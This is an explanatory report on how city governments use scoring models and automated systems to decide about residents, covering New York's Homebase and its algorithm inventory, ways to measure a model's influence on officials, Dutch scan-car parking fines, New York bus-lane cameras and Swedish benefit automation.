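# Automated and human-in-the-loop decisions in city government: how each affects individuals and who answers for them

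## How cities use models to decide about residents

City governments make many small decisions about individuals, such as who pays a fine, whose building an inspector visits, which child gets a place at which school, and which family receives help with the rent. Many cities now use models for some of these decisions. A model here is a procedure, usually developed from past records, that turns facts about a person or a case into a number or a category. It can be as simple as a page of questions with points for each answer, or as complicated as a machine-learning system that only a specialist could analyze.

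Cities often use models because they have more cases than their staff can handle. New York's fire department has about 330,000 buildings to inspect, and it schedules visits by a risk score from one (the highest risk) to nine, computed from past incidents, building features and calls to the city's 311 line, among other data. A city can also turn to a model because it distrusts the unaided judgement of its staff. New York's Department of Social Services scores people who apply for help with housing because research showed that its staff could not accurately predict which households would end up in a shelter. Both examples come from the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), a yearly inventory of such systems.

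Cities combine models and officials in two broad ways. An *automated decision* about a person takes effect without an official judging the individual case. A *human-in-the-loop decision* is made or approved by an official who has received a model's output. Statutes draw the line differently, and some procedures don't fit neatly into either category.

### One household's case, stage by stage

Homebase is New York City's programme for helping people stay out of homeless shelters. It has 26 locations and serves over 30,000 households a year, according to the NYC Human Resources Administration's *Homebase FAQ*. Seven non-profits under contract handle intake, according to Results for America, an organisation that catalogues social programmes. They take families who earn less than twice the federal poverty level or have recently left a shelter. A tenant who applies because she faces eviction therefore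 meets a caseworker who works for a non-profit, not the city.

Her case draws on her own answers and on records of other households. She answers questions about her age, schooling and job, any pregnancy, the eviction, discord at home, any move in the past year and earlier spells of homelessness. Analysts at the department and a team of academics built the questionnaire by looking for facts associated with later entry into a shelter among households that enrolled between 2004 and 2008. The department's researchers revised it in 2023 using data from 2013 to 2016. A tenant who applies in 2026 therefore gets points based on what happened to other applicants about ten years earlier, in a different rental market.

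Homebase's model is a questionnaire in which each answer is worth points, and the total is the tenant's *score*. A score is the number a model gives a person or case, usually an estimated probability of some future event. Homebase's score is not a probability, but a higher total goes with a greater risk of entering a shelter.

The *threshold* is the score at which a case receives different treatment. Applicants who reach it qualify for full Homebase services, such as financial assistance and case management, and those below it get a brief version. A *flag* marks a score that has reached the threshold. In an example that the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation gives its agencies, a person with more than a 20% probability of homelessness within 24 months counts as high risk, and a person between 5% and 20% as medium. Only the category moves on to the next stage, so whoever handles the cases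 next sees "medium" for a person at 19% and "high" for a person at 21%, although their risks are nearly the same. Somebody has to choose the threshold. The City of Spokane's *Targeted Prevention Eligibility Screening Tool* (2025), a paper form for similar help in Washington State, has a maximum of 43 points and a blank line for the required score.

An official, or in New York a contractor's employee acting as one, handles the next step. An *override* is an official's decision that departs from what the model recommends. Homebase workers may override a limited number of results, and only with a supervisor's permission. In Spokane, staff who approve a household below the required score must write a brief explanation and get a supervisor to sign. In both cities, a worker must involve a supervisor to help someone with too few points, but not to follow the score. *Discretion* is the room an official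 has to choose between lawful outcomes in an individual case. Homebase workers have some, but the rules limit how often they can use it.

The decision is whether the tenant receives full or brief services. The city's description of the questionnaire mentions no appeal, so it is unclear what she can do if she thinks the decision is wrong. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes an older case from the Netherlands in which the appeal stage is clearer. A roadside camera photographs a speeding car's licence plate. Police clerks enter the data into a computer network, and a central collection agency's system turns the file into a fine and sends it out. An official first considers the case only if the driver appeals to the public prosecutor, which few drivers do.

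At the start of both procedures, people choose the records, the event to predict, the points or the tariff, and the threshold. The Bronx tenant then meets with a worker who can occasionally obtain a different result for her. Dutch clerks also handle the driver's file, but they check addresses and process payments and make no legal assessment, so the fine is an automated decision even though several people may have worked on the file. At the appeal stage, a person is involved in the Dutch procedure only if the driver asks for one.

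### How discretion moved from the front desk to the design office

Officials used to have much more discretion than either of these procedures allows. The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of that discretion in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He argued that welfare workers, police officers and others who deal with the public in person work under pressure with rules that do not settle every case, and that the routines they invent to cope become the policy people experience.

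Officials at the Dutch student-grants office once knew many of the students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They granted a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

Bovens and Zouridis trace how computers changed that office. It began using them in the mid-1960s to store data and print letters. To automate each step, the office had to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s, officials who were formally responsible for assessing every application were in practice pressing a button to accept the computer's answer. From 1986, clerks only typed in forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a *screen-level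 bureaucracy*. Once students began to enter their own data, the clerks' jobs started to disappear too. The office was becoming a *system-level bureaucracy*, where staff build, link and maintain systems that process routine cases without human involvement.

Discretion passed to the people who wrote the software. Statutes contain vague terms, and a designer who turns a statute into a decision tree has to decide what each term means for every future applicant. The designers of the student-grants system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected.

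One advantage of this is that a student's car can't affect the grant if the software has no data on it, and two students with the same facts get the same grant. But the older safeguards were developed for individual decisions. A superior countersigned the official's letter, and a judge could review how the official had weighed the case. Neither does much to check the choices developers make when they design the software. Bovens and Zouridis asked who checks the developers and whom they answer to for how they turn law into code. They saw this as a question of political control more than of legality, because a designer in effect drafts rules.

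How far the shift has gone depends on the kind of work. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that computers made 77% of Dutch child-benefit decisions in 2014 and settle about 90% of the country's 11 million annual tax returns. They limit their argument to large agencies like these and make no claims about police, social work, schools or courts, which make up much of city government. Some of the research they review also challenges the idea that automation simply takes discretion away from frontline staff. In one study, inspectors found ways to protect their discretion after computers were introduced, and in another, discretion had become less visible rather than moving elsewhere. Staff who enter data into a system can also still influence the result. A Homebase worker who has to decide whether a family quarrel counts as "discord" could affect the score without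 overriding anything.

Goldsmith and Yang (2026) argue in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* that AI in city government redistributes discretion among front-line staff, managers and technical staff rather than simply removing it. Their paper is mainly conceptual, so its cases illustrate the claim but do not test it. In the most useful case, the Swedish municipalities of Mölndal and Malmö use software to handle the repetitive parts of social assistance applications and suggest decisions. Caseworkers step in when the data conflict or a client's circumstances call for judgement. They also worked with local developers on the automated rules, so they shared in design choices that Bovens and Zouridis described as passing to system designers alone.

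### New York's inventory and its four levels of autonomy

New York is one of a few cities that publish which algorithms their agencies use, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). Local Law 35 of 2022 requires agencies to report every year on their "algorithmic tools". The legal definition, reproduced in NYC Open Data's *Algorithmic Tools Compliance Report*, covers technology that is derived from machine learning, predictive analytics or similar data analysis and that agencies use to make, or help make, decisions that materially affect the public. It excludes spreadsheets, calculators and spellcheckers.

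Eleven agencies reported 31 tools for 2022. The total rose to 46 for 2023, 55 for 2024 and 86 for 2025. In the 2025 count, 19 agencies reported tools and another 39 reported that they had none. Part of the latest rise comes from fuller reporting. For example, the Comptroller's office reported for the first time and listed a translation widget it has used since 2014.

The 2025 edition was the first in which agencies had to state how much autonomy each tool has. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation set out four levels and illustrated them all with the same imaginary tool, which scores a resident's need for supportive services. The last column of the table shows the number of entries at each level. The office printed one Microsoft Copilot entry twice, and the table counts it once.

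| Level | What the tool does | The city's example | Tools in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Does not act on its output; staff use or disregard it at will | A case manager sees the score as one of several pieces of information when deciding who is eligible | 40 |
| Supervised | Acts only with an employee's explicit permission | The case manager locks in the score or substitutes a rating of their own before deciding who can enter the programme | 23 |
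| Monitored | Acts unless an employee overrides it | A manager can reject the score and substitute another rating, but must document the reason | 11 |
| Fully autonomous | Acts without any employee intervention | A resident whose score meets the threshold is enrolled automatically | 12 |

None of the 12 fully autonomous tools decides a resident's case. Five caption or transcribe meetings and broadcasts, two translate web pages, and three are chatbots, one of which the city shut down in February 2026. Another detects floods in road camera footage. The twelfth shows pupils whether their chance of getting into a particular high school is high, medium or low. Most of the 23 supervised tools also have little to do with decisions about people, since 13 of them help the public health laboratory analyse the genomes of viruses and bacteria.

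The tools that come closest to deciding a resident's case are at the monitored level. They include Homebase, whose rules are tighter than the city's example of this level, in which a manager may substitute another rating at will as long as the reason is recorded. They also include the school-admissions match, which uses a method called deferred acceptance to place children in programmes ranging from classes for three-year-olds to high schools. Each child "proposes" to the first programme on the family's list. A programme with more proposals than seats keeps the children it ranks highest, for instance by lottery number, and rejects the rest, who then propose to their next choice and may displace children whom that programme had been holding. Matches become final only when every child has a seat or has run out of choices. If no employee looks at a particular child's match before it takes effect,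 the match is an automated decision as defined here, although the city classifies the tool one level below full autonomy.

The inventory is also an incomplete record of automated decisions, because the law covers only tools that rely on data analysis, and much automation involves none. Under the office's guidance, for example, a web form that applies eligibility criteria fixed by state law does not count as an algorithmic tool, even though it helps decide who gets a benefit. By the same reasoning, a system that applied a set fine to a set speed, like the Dutch one, could be left off the list. The list may also omit tools that the law does cover. Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* reports that critics call the list imperfect, and describes a tool that assesses residents' photographs and videos of idling cars and advises on whether an offence took place. That tool does not appear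 in the March 2026 edition of the city's report.

Even a perfect inventory of a typical American city's models would not cover every model that affects its residents. In many parts of the United States, a county court sets bail and a county or state agency investigates child abuse, so the model may belong to a government outside the mayor's control. New York, where each of the five boroughs is also a county, is unusual in having its own child-protection agency and jails. The city's inventory includes tools from both, including one that ranks child-protection investigations for extra review.

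The four levels record whether a tool acts on its output, but tools on the same level can differ widely in how much that output affects the outcome. For example, one supervised tool identifies noisy mufflers from roadside recordings, and staff review the recordings before deciding whether to issue a summons. Another supervised tool estimates how much a teacher's pupils have progressed and feeds into an annual rating, which state law makes "a significant factor" in decisions about the teacher's employment.

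Even a tool labelled informative can in practice determine what people receive. The Department of Correction uses one to classify newly admitted people as being at high or low risk of reoffending within a year of release, and staff then offer extra support to the high-risk group. If staff follow the classification every time, it determines who receives the support, just as automatic enrolment would. Readers can't tell from the label whether staff do this. Agencies choose the label themselves, and they report 18 items about each tool, including its vendor and training data, but not the number of times staff overrode it.

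## How to measure a model's influence when an official decides

To measure a model's influence, a researcher has to compare what officials decide when they see its output with what they would have decided without it. Knowing how often staff override a tool, which New York's agencies do not report, would not be enough, because staff who accept a recommendation might have made the same decision anyway.

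Under automation, the city investigates a person exactly when their score is at or above a threshold. When an official decides, the decision depends on the score, the rest of the file and whatever else the official knows, such as how an applicant came across in an interview. Two people with the same score can then get different decisions, and nobody can tell from either decision alone whether the score made a difference.

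*Indirect influence* is the change in decisions that happens because an official has seen a model's output or because the output has steered them. For a flag, it is

P(*D* = 1 | do(flag)) − P(*D* = 1 | do(no flag))

where P stands for probability. The word "do" is notation from the study of cause and effect. It means that somebody outside the process puts a flag on the file, or hides the model's output, and leaves everything else about the file as it was. The formula therefore compares an official's likely decision on a file that has a flag with the likely decision on the same file when the official sees no output at all. Without "do", it would compare files that the model flagged with files that it did not, and those differ in many other ways. The result is 0 if officials ignore flags, and 1 if a flag always leads to an investigation that would not have happened otherwise. It is negative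 if officials react against the flags.

### An invented benefits office

Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 files and a model that flags 100 of them for investigation. The table compares what staff do with the flags, what they do without them, and what would happen if the office automated the decision.

| | 100 flagged files | 900 other files | All files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations if staff see no flags | 40 | 45 | 85 |
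| Investigations if staff see the flags | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Investigations under automation | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Decisions that the flags change | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Decisions that automation would change | 60 | 45 | 105 |

For the flagged files, the indirect influence is 70% minus 40%, or 30 percentage points. An analyst who only had records from after the model's introduction might instead compare the 70% of flagged files that staff investigate with the 3% of other files, and credit the model with the 67-point difference. About half of that difference would exist without the flags, because staff find the same files suspicious and would investigate 40% of them and 5% of the rest on their own.

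The model also affects people it does not flag. Staff are less likely to investigate a file when they know it has no flag, so they investigate 30 of these files instead of 45. The total number of investigations rises by only 15, even though 45 people got a different decision.

*Retained influence* is the number of decisions a model changes when an official decides, divided by the number it would change under full automation. Here it is 45/105, or 43%. Leaving the decision to staff removes a little over half of the model's influence, although the office investigates as many people as it would under automation.

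Retained influence is a measure built for this example, not a standard statistic. The 45 is a net figure, and the calculation assumes that no changes within either group cancel out. If the flags led staff to open 35 extra investigations among the flagged files and skip five they would otherwise have opened, the net change would still be 30, although 40 decisions had changed. If some changes do cancel out, 45 is the smallest number of decisions the flags could have changed.

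Some published measures are very similar. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows an AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own choice. It excludes cases where the two match, because there is nothing to choose between. In the benefits office, staff and model would differ on 105 files, and staff end up with the model's choice on 45 of them, so reliance is also 43% if no changes cancel out.

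Guo and colleagues' method requires knowing what each person would have chosen alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) includes a method for studies where some people decide with AI advice and others without it, so there is no record of what the advised people would have chosen alone. For each case, it divides the actual change in decisions between the two groups by the potential change, which is the share of the group without advice who disagreed with the AI. If people moved away from the advice, the method counts this as zero rather than a negative number, which can make the average influence look larger than it is.

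None of these measures shows whether the changes were improvements. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish between the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Two benefits offices could both have a retained influence of 43% even if one changed mostly mistaken decisions and the other mostly correct ones.

### Why agreement and override rates mislead

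The *agreement rate* is the share of cases in which the official's decision matches the model's recommendation. In the benefits office, staff investigate 70 of the flagged files and leave 870 of the others alone, so the agreement rate is 94%. This overstates how much staff defer to the model, because without seeing the flags they would have matched it on 40 flagged files and 855 others, or 89.5% of the total. Even staff who picked 85 files to investigate at random would match it on about 83%, because both they and the model leave most files alone.

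*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who follows the algorithm's recommendation with some probability, *J*, and otherwise decides independently. Independent decisions will often match the recommendation too, so *J* is a lower bound on how often the judge and the algorithm agree. If *a* is the agreement rate without the algorithm, and the judge is equally likely to follow it in every case, the agreement rate with it is *J* + (1 − *J*)*a*. In the benefits office *a* is 89.5%, and a *J* of 43% gives the 94%. The rate would be 89.5% if staff ignored the model and 100% if they always followed it, so no influence and full automation differ by only about ten percentage points. An auditor who does not know *a* can't tell from the agreement rate where an office falls between the two.

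*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2007) reports a 2005 Swiss trial of a system that predicted, for each unemployed person, how many months of stable employment would follow from each available training or job programme. Half of the caseworkers in the pilot offices, chosen at random, could look up the predictions. The researchers also computed predictions for the other half's clients but did not show them to anyone. Caseworkers assigned the top-ranked programme to 12% of their clients, whether or not they had access to the predictions. On a looser definition, which counted any programme in the statistically best group, the figure was 29% both with and without access.

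The agreement in this trial therefore reflects no detectable influence. The agreement rate also varied a lot between regions. On the looser definition, caseworkers with access to the system agreed with it in 44% of cases in Basel and 19% in Zürich. Caseworkers without access agreed with it at almost the same rates, 45% in Basel and 18% in Zürich. Without this control group, Basel's caseworkers would have seemed more than twice as willing as Zürich's to follow the system. One reason for the lack of influence is that many caseworkers never looked at the predictions. Leaving aside Geneva, where staff ignored the system almost completely, caseworkers opened the predictions for only 37% of the clients for whom they could.

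An override rate has the same weakness as an agreement rate, because one is roughly 100% minus the other. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that clerks at Polish job centres, where a computer sorted unemployed people into groups, overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. This could mean that the computer determined almost everything, or that clerks would have put nearly everyone in the same group themselves. Staff accounts make the first explanation more plausible, because they describe clerks who mostly lacked time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble with supervisors. The 1% alone would not have revealed those reasons, and it cannot be used to calculate how many people ended up in a different group because of the computer.

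### Withholding the output at random

The most direct way to estimate indirect influence is to show officials the model's output in some cases, chosen at random, and hide it in the rest. With enough cases, the two sets will be alike on average, so a clear difference in decisions must come from the output. The model still has to score the cases where its output is hidden, so that researchers know what it would have recommended. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) call this silent deployment in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. An analyst could use it to find that staff in the benefits office investigate only 40 of the 100 files in question when they see no flags. Researchers have run randomised trials with judges (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020) and in child protection (*Better Together?*, 2025).

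Officials learn from the model. After some months, a caseworker may know what sort of file gets flagged and look harder at such files even when the flag is hidden. The model has then influenced both the cases with visible flags and those with hidden ones, so the difference between them understates its effect. Staff may instead see so many false alarms that they stop paying attention to the flags. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour.

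They recommend randomly assigning decision-makers instead of single cases. Some always see the model's output, some never do, and others start or stop at different dates. This separates the effect of first seeing the output from the effect of getting used to it. It also shows whether people who lose access after long use decide differently from people who never had it, which matters to a city worried about its staff losing their skills. But the design needs a fair number of officials, and a small city office may have only a handful doing the same job.

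A model's influence could also depend on the share of cases in which officials see its output. One assumption that *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* examines is that judges respond more to an algorithm as they see it in more of their cases. If this is right, a trial that shows the score in half of all cases will underestimate its influence once officials see it in every case.

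### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Once a city uses a model for everyone, it may be unwilling to hide the output from anybody, but it can still measure the model's influence by comparing people just below and just above the threshold for a flag. These people are nearly alike, so if caseworkers treat them very differently, the flag is the likely reason. When the decision is automated, the share of people who receive a service jumps from 0% to 100% at the threshold. When officials decide, the jump is smaller, and its size measures the flag's influence on cases near the threshold.

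Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that researchers need a "fuzzy" version of it when a score informs decisions without determining them. The paper adds that they may have to collect extra data because the original scores are not always on record.

The method also doesn't measure the model's influence on people far from the threshold. If officials see both the score and the flag, the jump measures only what the flag adds. The comparison fails if staff can move people across the threshold, as Homebase workers might by how they record a tenant's answers, because the people just above it will then differ from those just below it.

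Another problem arises when something else changes at the same threshold. Albright (2025) faced this in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a study of bail in Kentucky. From June 2011, the state recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants whom an algorithm rated as low or moderate risk. Other relevant factors changed at the line between moderate and high risk, so a simple comparison of defendants on either side would have mixed their effects with that of the recommendation. Because those factors were already there before June 2011, Albright could compare the size of the jump at that line before and after the policy.

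Judges could also see the risk ratings before the policy, and Albright estimates that they used the ratings in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining 20%, Albright finds that the recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the line. This increase is the effect of adding a recommendation to a prediction that judges mostly used already. A city could therefore change many decisions by adding the words "investigation recommended" to a score, without altering the model.

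### Asking officials for their own judgement first

Researchers can also have each official make an initial decision, then show the official the model's output and record the final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance on AI, reports that this two-stage procedure has become standard in recent work. Researchers can then calculate the *switch fraction*, the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. In the benefits office this would be 45 out of 1,000, or 4.5%. The figure is low because staff and model agree on most files from the start, and as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, those files provide no evidence about reliance.

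When officials give a number instead of a yes or no, researchers can use the *weight of advice*. It is the shift towards the advice divided by the initial distance from it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a caseworker puts a family's risk of homelessness at 30%, sees a score of 50% and revises the estimate to 38%, the weight on the score is the 8-point revision divided by the 20-point gap, or 0.4. The weight is 0 if the caseworker ignores the score and 1 if they adopt it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that, unlike the switch fraction, this measure works for numerical estimates. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the average weight was 0.38 for advice from a company's AI, 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a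 human expert.

These averages depend on some choices about the data. The weight is undefined if the initial estimate equals the advice, and it can become very large if the two are close. Someone who starts at 49, sees advice of 50 and ends at 53 has a weight of 4. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* therefore excludes cases with a gap of less than five units, then sets any remaining weights below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.

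A larger problem for cities is that an official's estimate can change without changing the decision. If the caseworker offers help only to families with a risk above 40%, raising the estimate from 30% to 38% makes no difference to the family. A decision can also change when the estimate doesn't, as Arni and Körtner (2026) found in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, a study of 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers at public employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. The caseworkers predicted how long newly registered job seekers would be out of work, then saw an algorithm's prediction in a random half of cases.

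About three months later, the caseworkers updated their predictions for 1,174 of the job seekers. Their predictions changed considerably even where they had not seen the algorithm's, presumably because they had got to know the people. Seeing the algorithm's prediction added only a modest further shift. Without a control group, a weight of advice calculation would have counted much of what the caseworkers learned themselves as the algorithm's influence.

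Yet the caseworkers did act differently. When they saw a prediction of short unemployment, they were more likely to schedule a second meeting within a month. This was the opposite of what the canton intended, since it had introduced the algorithm to direct support to people at risk of long-term unemployment. Measuring only the caseworkers' estimates would have shown a weak influence and missed the change in who got an early second meeting.

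Asking for a first judgement may also change the model's influence, because an official who has committed to an answer may be more reluctant to abandon it than one who sees the score first. One alternative is to collect officials' preferences for many cases in advance. In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) worked with a city department whose inspectors ranked restaurants by how likely they were to have health violations. The department then mixed the inspectors' top choices with those of two algorithms in random order, without explaining that some came from algorithms. Inspectors were half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices as their own. The study compares visits to two sets of restaurants, whereas retained influence compares the number of visits the algorithms changed with the number they would have changed under automation.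 The result therefore does not mean that retained influence was 50%.

### Two models and one applicant

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still give the same person different scores. Researchers can therefore measure a model's influence by scoring everyone with both models, choosing at random which score the official sees, and checking whether people do better when the official sees the more favourable one. Neither model is known to be worse, so this method is easier to defend than deliberately showing officials scores that are too low.

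Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, did this with 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in its 2022 admissions cycle. The university had made standardised tests optional and used a model to help admissions officers decide which applications needed their attention. Lee and colleagues built two versions of the model with the same inputs and method, training one on applicants from 2020–21 and the other on applicants from both 2019–20 and 2020–21. On a common measure of how well a model ranks people, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the versions scored 86.9 and 87.8 on 2020–21 applicants left out of their training data.

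Each version gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10 based on the predicted probability of admission. The two scores differed for 14,305 applicants, or 73.2%. One of the two scores, chosen at random, appeared alongside the application, and the admissions officers did not know which version it came from.

Among these 14,305 applicants, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points. The standard error, which indicates how much the estimate would vary by chance, was 0.33 percentage points, so the true effect could easily be zero. If officers had been following the scores, the effect should have grown with the gap between the two scores, but it rose and fell without a consistent pattern. Lee and colleagues separately examined the 3,561 applicants whose two scores differed and included at least one 9 or 10. These applicants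 had a better chance of admission, so an effect should have been easier to detect, but showing the higher score lowered that chance by an estimated half a percentage point.

Lee and colleagues conclude that their data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. Only about 4% of the applicants with differing scores got in, so a one-point effect would improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The experiment is strong evidence that officers did not simply follow the score, but weaker evidence that the score made no difference to anyone.

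Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores were meaningful inputs to the decisions, but the same pattern would appear even if no officer had looked at the scores, because both versions of the model had learned to predict the university's admissions decisions. As with the agreement rate, a close match between scores and decisions is not evidence that the scores influenced the decisions.

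The experiment also measures something narrower than the trials that withhold a score. Every officer saw a score for every applicant, so it cannot show whether having scores at all changed who got in, for example because officers read high-scoring applications first. Lee and colleagues also cannot tell whether the officers gave the score little weight, or gave it considerable weight but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same.

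The finding probably does not apply to many city officials. The admissions officers were experienced, had essays and recommendation letters to read, and received the score as a rough guide to where to look, with no threshold at any stage. Homebase does apply a threshold, and its workers have much less freedom to depart from the result. If two versions of the Homebase questionnaire put a tenant on opposite sides of the threshold, the choice of version would probably determine what help she received. Lee and colleagues warn that results may differ where scores are closely tied to decisions, or where staff lack expertise or discretion. Their finding is more relevant to tools that New York labels "informative", but only if staff have enough time and information to form their own view.

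Cities could use the method more widely because they replace their models from time to time. When New York's Department of Social Services revised the Homebase questionnaire in 2023, for example, it could have scored applicants with both versions for a few months and randomly chosen which result the caseworker saw. That would have been fair only if the versions were about equally accurate, which is doubtful when a city revises a model because the old version is out of date. The city would also need many cases. Even with 19,545 applications, Lee and colleagues could not rule out an effect of one percentage point, and an office that handles a few hundred cases a year could detect only a very large effect.

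## Decisions made without an official

When software decides a case by itself, its output is the decision, so nobody needs to estimate the model's influence. The result depends on the software's rule and the data it receives, and the resident usually learns about both from a letter. These city systems are often technically simple. They check whether a driver has paid, whether a household's income has changed or how far a child lives from a school, and don't predict what anyone will do.

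### Parking fines from scan cars

Dutch municipalities tax parking. A driver who parks in a paid zone without paying or holding a permit owes the tax plus up to €78.80 in costs. Drivers register their licence plates when they pay, so a municipality can check the plate instead of looking for a ticket behind the windscreen. At least 40 municipalities now do this with scan cars, according to *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), a study by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The study draws on a survey of nine of them.

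An employee drives down the street while cameras photograph the parked cars. Software reads each plate and looks it up in a national register of parking rights. If the register shows a permit or payment, the system deletes the photographs. Otherwise it sends them to an enforcement office. One supplier says a scan car can check 1,200 cars an hour.

An enforcement officer always makes the final choice, so the fine is formally a human-in-the-loop decision. But in four of the nine municipalities, officers see only the photographs and some data about the car. Three others send a colleague to the street in unclear cases, and two send one every time. Officers have no set time limit, but the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 reported that they judge dozens of images a minute. Where nobody visits the street, the result for the driver is close to full automation, because the officer knows little beyond what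 the camera recorded. Courts in Florida have had to settle a similar question about red-light camera tickets, which was whether a police officer who approves a ticket with a click has made the decision.

The authority estimates that scan cars make 250 to 375 million scans a year, which lead to 3 to 5 million fines. Drivers contest 500,000 to 750,000 of these fines and win in 300,000 to 450,000 cases. Municipalities therefore cancel about one in ten of all fines after an objection, although a few municipalities' figures include fines cancelled for other reasons. Some wrongly fined drivers never object, so the authority expects that more than 10% of all fines are wrong. A municipality would have to re-examine a sample of uncontested fines to find out how many more.

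The software seldom misreads a plate, but a photograph taken from a passing car can miss the reason a driver did not have to pay, such as unloading goods. Disabled drivers have a paper card that is tied to the person rather than the plate, and an officer who has only photographs may not see it. In other cases the municipality's own data are wrong. One resident reported a new licence plate but received nine fines and a wheel clamp in a short time because the municipality had not saved the change properly.

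Fines pile up because scan cars come round often and their fines arrive by letter. A driver would find a ticket under the windscreen wiper the same day, but a letter takes days, and by then the car may have several more fines. Payment deadlines range from 14 to 30 days. In January 2025, seven of the nine municipalities required drivers to pay even while an objection was pending, though a few have since changed this. One large city may clamp a car with more than five unpaid fines. The owner then has 24 hours to pay them all plus €158, or the city tows the car for another €461. The authority calculated that five fines in one day could grow to about €1,000 within three weeks.

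The errors came to light mainly through objections, ombudsmen and the regional press. Municipalities mostly correct them one driver at a time, and some recurred unchanged for years despite repeated objections. Five of the nine municipalities have a *circuit breaker*, an automatic limit that stops fines from accumulating, such as a maximum of one a day. Another relies on residents to get in touch if something seems wrong.

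It is unclear whether fines are wrong more often with scan cars than they were with officers on foot. The authority concludes that scan cars have sharply increased the share of wrong fines, but it also states that its data are too incomplete to compare enforcement with and without them. It has better evidence that the number of wrong fines is large.

### Bus-lane tickets in New York

New York fines drivers who stop in a bus lane or at a bus stop, or who double-park in a bus's way. The fine is $50 for a first offence and up to $250 for repeat offences within 12 months, according to the City of New York's *MTA bus camera violations*. Cameras behind the windscreens of buses record the street. Software from Hayden AI identifies vehicles and checks whether they have stopped where they shouldn't, which requires a correct map of the kerb. The cameras had led to more than 530,000 violations since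 2019 by the time NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations* reported thousands of errors.

On two routes, about 3,800 vehicles received wrong tickets. More than 870 of them were parked legally between sections of bus lane, in places the system did not recognise as legal parking. The others were fined during a 60-day warning period, when nobody was supposed to pay. The wrong tickets made up less than 1% of all tickets since 2019, but they went to people who used the same few streets. George Han, who lives on the Upper East Side, received about a dozen, including three in one day.

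An employee of the city's transportation department is supposed to review the video of every alleged violation before a ticket goes out. Reviewers still approved hundreds of tickets for legally parked cars, including one printed with a photograph of the car in a legal spot. The department would not explain how this happened or say how many reviewers it has. The city's traffic cameras of all kinds produce more than 40,000 violations a day.

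Rose (2025), in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers*, reports that Han first tried to fight his tickets in court, with little success. He received letters of apology only after a local television station covered the story. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the buses, then reversed all 3,800 tickets and promised refunds to those who had paid. Hayden AI said the cause was "a configuration issue" and had nothing to do with the AI. If so, better image recognition would not have prevented the mistake, because the system could recognise a car perfectly and still apply the wrong parking rule to it.

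### Monthly benefit decisions in Trelleborg

A wrong decision about a benefit can cost a household much more than a wrong parking ticket. Trelleborg, a Swedish city of about 40,000 people, was the first municipality in the country to let software decide on financial aid, the support of last resort for people who cannot cover their living costs. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation* (2020), first-time applicants meet a caseworker and must then reapply every month, and the software can decide reapplications submitted online.

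The software compares the income and expenses that the applicant enters with the previous month's. It also retrieves tax, income and student-loan data from a database that combines the records of seven agencies. It then applies fixed rules to approve or reject the application. If the applicant's situation has changed significantly, the software passes the application to a caseworker instead.

About one in three reapplications goes through without a caseworker. According to figures that Schlyter (2018) presented for the municipality, the software calculated the benefit in 63% to 79% of cases each month from January to August, but decided the case and paid the benefit in only 26% to 37%.

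Suppose an applicant meets a caseworker in January and applies again in April. If the software finds no significant change, the April decision is automated, and no caseworker has judged that application. The municipality argues that every applicant still receives an individual assessment, because a caseworker meets each of them once and examines any new circumstances. Most other bodies thought at the time that Swedish law did not let municipalities automate these decisions.

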